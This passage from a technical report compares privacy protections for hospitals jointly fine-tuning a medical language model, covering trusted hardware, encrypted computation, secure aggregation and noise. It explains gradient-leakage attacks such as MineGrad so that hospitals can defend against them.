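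Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling, because the server can control when each upload is used once it holds all the data. In another comparison on an English model, each device contributed to at most three rounds under the new system instead of eight under the old one, with at least 1,822 rounds between contributions instead of 561. For a privacy budget of 0.232, the new system needed a noise level of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54. The new system also reached more people. For a Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, whereas the old system had used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days.

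The hospitals could not expect the same figures, because Google spreads the effect of its noise over millions of devices. Google's models are also much smaller, with up to 10 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has about 800 times as many, and Fed-MedLoRA's trainable module alone has four times as many. Daly and colleagues write that much larger models may need TEEs with GPUs and faster communication between machines.

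Users still have to trust the processor makers, AMD and Intel, and the people who audit the programs. They also have to trust the hardware to resist side channels, which reveal data indirectly, for example through timing or memory access patterns. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so they put secure aggregation inside the TEE as a second layer of protection. Google's operator can also see which encrypted uploads go into each training round, but not their contents.

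A hospital whose rules forbid notes from leaving the building, even encrypted, could not use this design. It could still train on site and send its update to a TEE that only averages updates. Daly and colleagues cite Meta's Papaya as a system that does this with phones. A TEE can also test each update on validation data, as Fed-MedLoRA+ requires, without showing the update to the coordinator.

### Computing on encrypted data

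Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot decrypt, so the server learns nothing about the inputs, results or intermediate values. This guarantee depends on mathematics, not on trust in a chip maker. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents HEIR, a compiler that converts a trained model into one that accepts encrypted inputs. Kun acknowledges a "nontrivial cost overhead" but reports that it is falling rapidly.

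Google's examples are still much simpler than fine-tuning a language model. In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026), Kun describes four small pretrained models, which HEIR converts for inference only. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B would also require computing encrypted gradients through 32 layers over many steps. Adding up encrypted updates is much simpler, and Google's one-message aggregation protocol already does something similar.

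Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random pieces held by different servers. To represent 11, for example, two servers might hold 47 and −36. The servers can add such numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication, and a transformer needs billions of multiplications per token. The hospitals would also have to trust that the servers don't combine their pieces. For models of this size, aggregation and trusted hardware are more practical.

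### Who sets the architecture and weights

A server that chooses the model's architecture and weights can make an update reveal far more than it normally would. Sami and colleagues demonstrated this for LoRA with an attack called MineGrad, in which the server supplies both the LoRA matrices and a tampered version of the frozen base model.

Each row of the gradient of the adapter matrix $A$, which multiplies the token vectors, is a weighted sum of those vectors. The server alters the base model's position vectors so that one chosen token has by far the largest weight in each row. It also alters the layers so that they pass the vectors on almost unchanged. Each row then reveals one token, so at rank 4, which gives four rows per layer, four layers are enough for a text of 16 tokens.

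On texts of this length, MineGrad recovered nearly everything from RoBERTa and BERT-Base. With 64 texts per batch, it still recovered 42 to 52 per cent of the tokens, depending on the dataset. Lowering the rank to 2 did not help the client, because the server could compensate by using more layers. Longer texts were harder to recover.

This attack depends on the client accepting whatever base model the server sends. Sami and colleagues consider this realistic because users often download models without checking them, and training on phones runs in the background. A hospital, however, can easily download the base model from its publisher and compare the file's fingerprint with a published value.

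The hospitals can also fix the module's architecture in a contract, though they then have to agree on any later change. A shared seed lets them check the module's starting values but not its weights in later rounds. An attested TEE could make those later weights checkable by proving that the server computed the average honestly. Without one, the hospitals should at least check that they all received the same weights, so that the server cannot send a detector to only one of them.

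### Where to add noise

Noise is the only measure discussed here that limits what an adversary can learn from the sum or the finished model, regardless of the attack. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add less noise. If the sum needs noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, each of the ten hospitals adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, instead of the full $\sigma$ it would need to protect its update alone.

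One hospital's share of the noise is too small to protect it alone, so its privacy also depends on the aggregation protocol and the other participants. If nine of the ten hospitals pool their records of the noise they added and subtract it, only a tenth of the noise variance remains. The hospitals can guard against some collusion by adding more noise than they would otherwise need, but this reduces accuracy.

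Each hospital should combine all of a patient's notes before it clips the gradient, so that the privacy budget applies to the patient rather than to each note. Each note from a patient with many notes will then have less influence on the model.

Clipping does not replace noise. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 texts with or without clipping, but none at any noise level they tested. One such result is not enough for a hospital to choose its noise level, because some attacks withstand more noise than others. In tests by Kalikman and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 completely defeated the DAGER attack, but their own attack still scored 71 on word overlap for a single passage when the noise was 100 times stronger. The fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed about the same up to 0.01, so the hospitals could have added more noise with little loss of accuracy.

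### Frozen weights, small modules and single vectors

Freezing the backbone prevents embedding-table updates from revealing which words a client used. But it also keeps every layer below the first trainable module identical to the public model, even during many local training steps. An adversary can therefore compute the vectors that enter that module for any candidate text. In this respect, freezing makes the third premise easier to satisfy.

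Sharing fewer parameters makes reconstruction harder, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of the risk. Badiya and colleagues point out that a low-rank gradient may no longer determine a private image uniquely, but text has far fewer possible values than an image. The hospital's 3,200 tokens can be encoded in at most 54,400 bits, while one pair of rank-16 matrices takes up about 2.1 million bits at 16 bits per entry. The location of the parameters also matters. A classification head with two outputs has 8,192 weights, yet it can expose a note's vector more directly than Fed-MedLoRA's 42 million LoRA weights do.

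Exposing only one token's vector gives real protection against reconstruction, since Zhao and colleagues recovered only part of even a short passage from a single vector. But it gives almost no protection against membership inference, because a server that can compute the exact last-token vector for a candidate letter can check whether the letter was used by comparing that vector with the exposed one.

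### Designs compared

The table applies to the ten hospitals, assuming that they have checked the base model's fingerprint and that at least three take part in every round. In the designs without noise, the finished model may also reveal memorised training text.

| Design | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped split | Can recover most of the text from the token vectors | Can also return forged gradients | Sees at most the shared client-side layers |
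| Separate updates, full-width matrices | Can test for notes and often rebuild them if the tokens number fewer than the width | Can also plant a detector, if it controls the module | Sees only the average; known attacks work mainly on short texts |
| Separate updates, LoRA at rank 16 | Exact span test fails beyond 16 tokens; other tests remain possible | Can plant a detector if it may change the architecture | Sees only the average of the LoRA matrices |
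| Secure aggregation without noise | Sees only the sum; 32,000 tokens defeat the span test in most layers | Can plant a detector or invent participants | Can subtract its own update from the sum |
| Secure aggregation with shared noise | Formal limit, set by the budget | Same limit, if enough real hospitals add their noise | Slightly weaker limit, since it knows its own noise |
| Training in TEEs with noise | Sees the noisy model and which uploads each round uses | Must break the hardware or get a leaky program past the auditors | Formal limit on what the released model reveals |
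| Training on encrypted data | Learns nothing from the encrypted data | Cannot read the data, but may compute the wrong result unless the hospitals can verify it | Sees the finished model, which needs noise for a formal limit |
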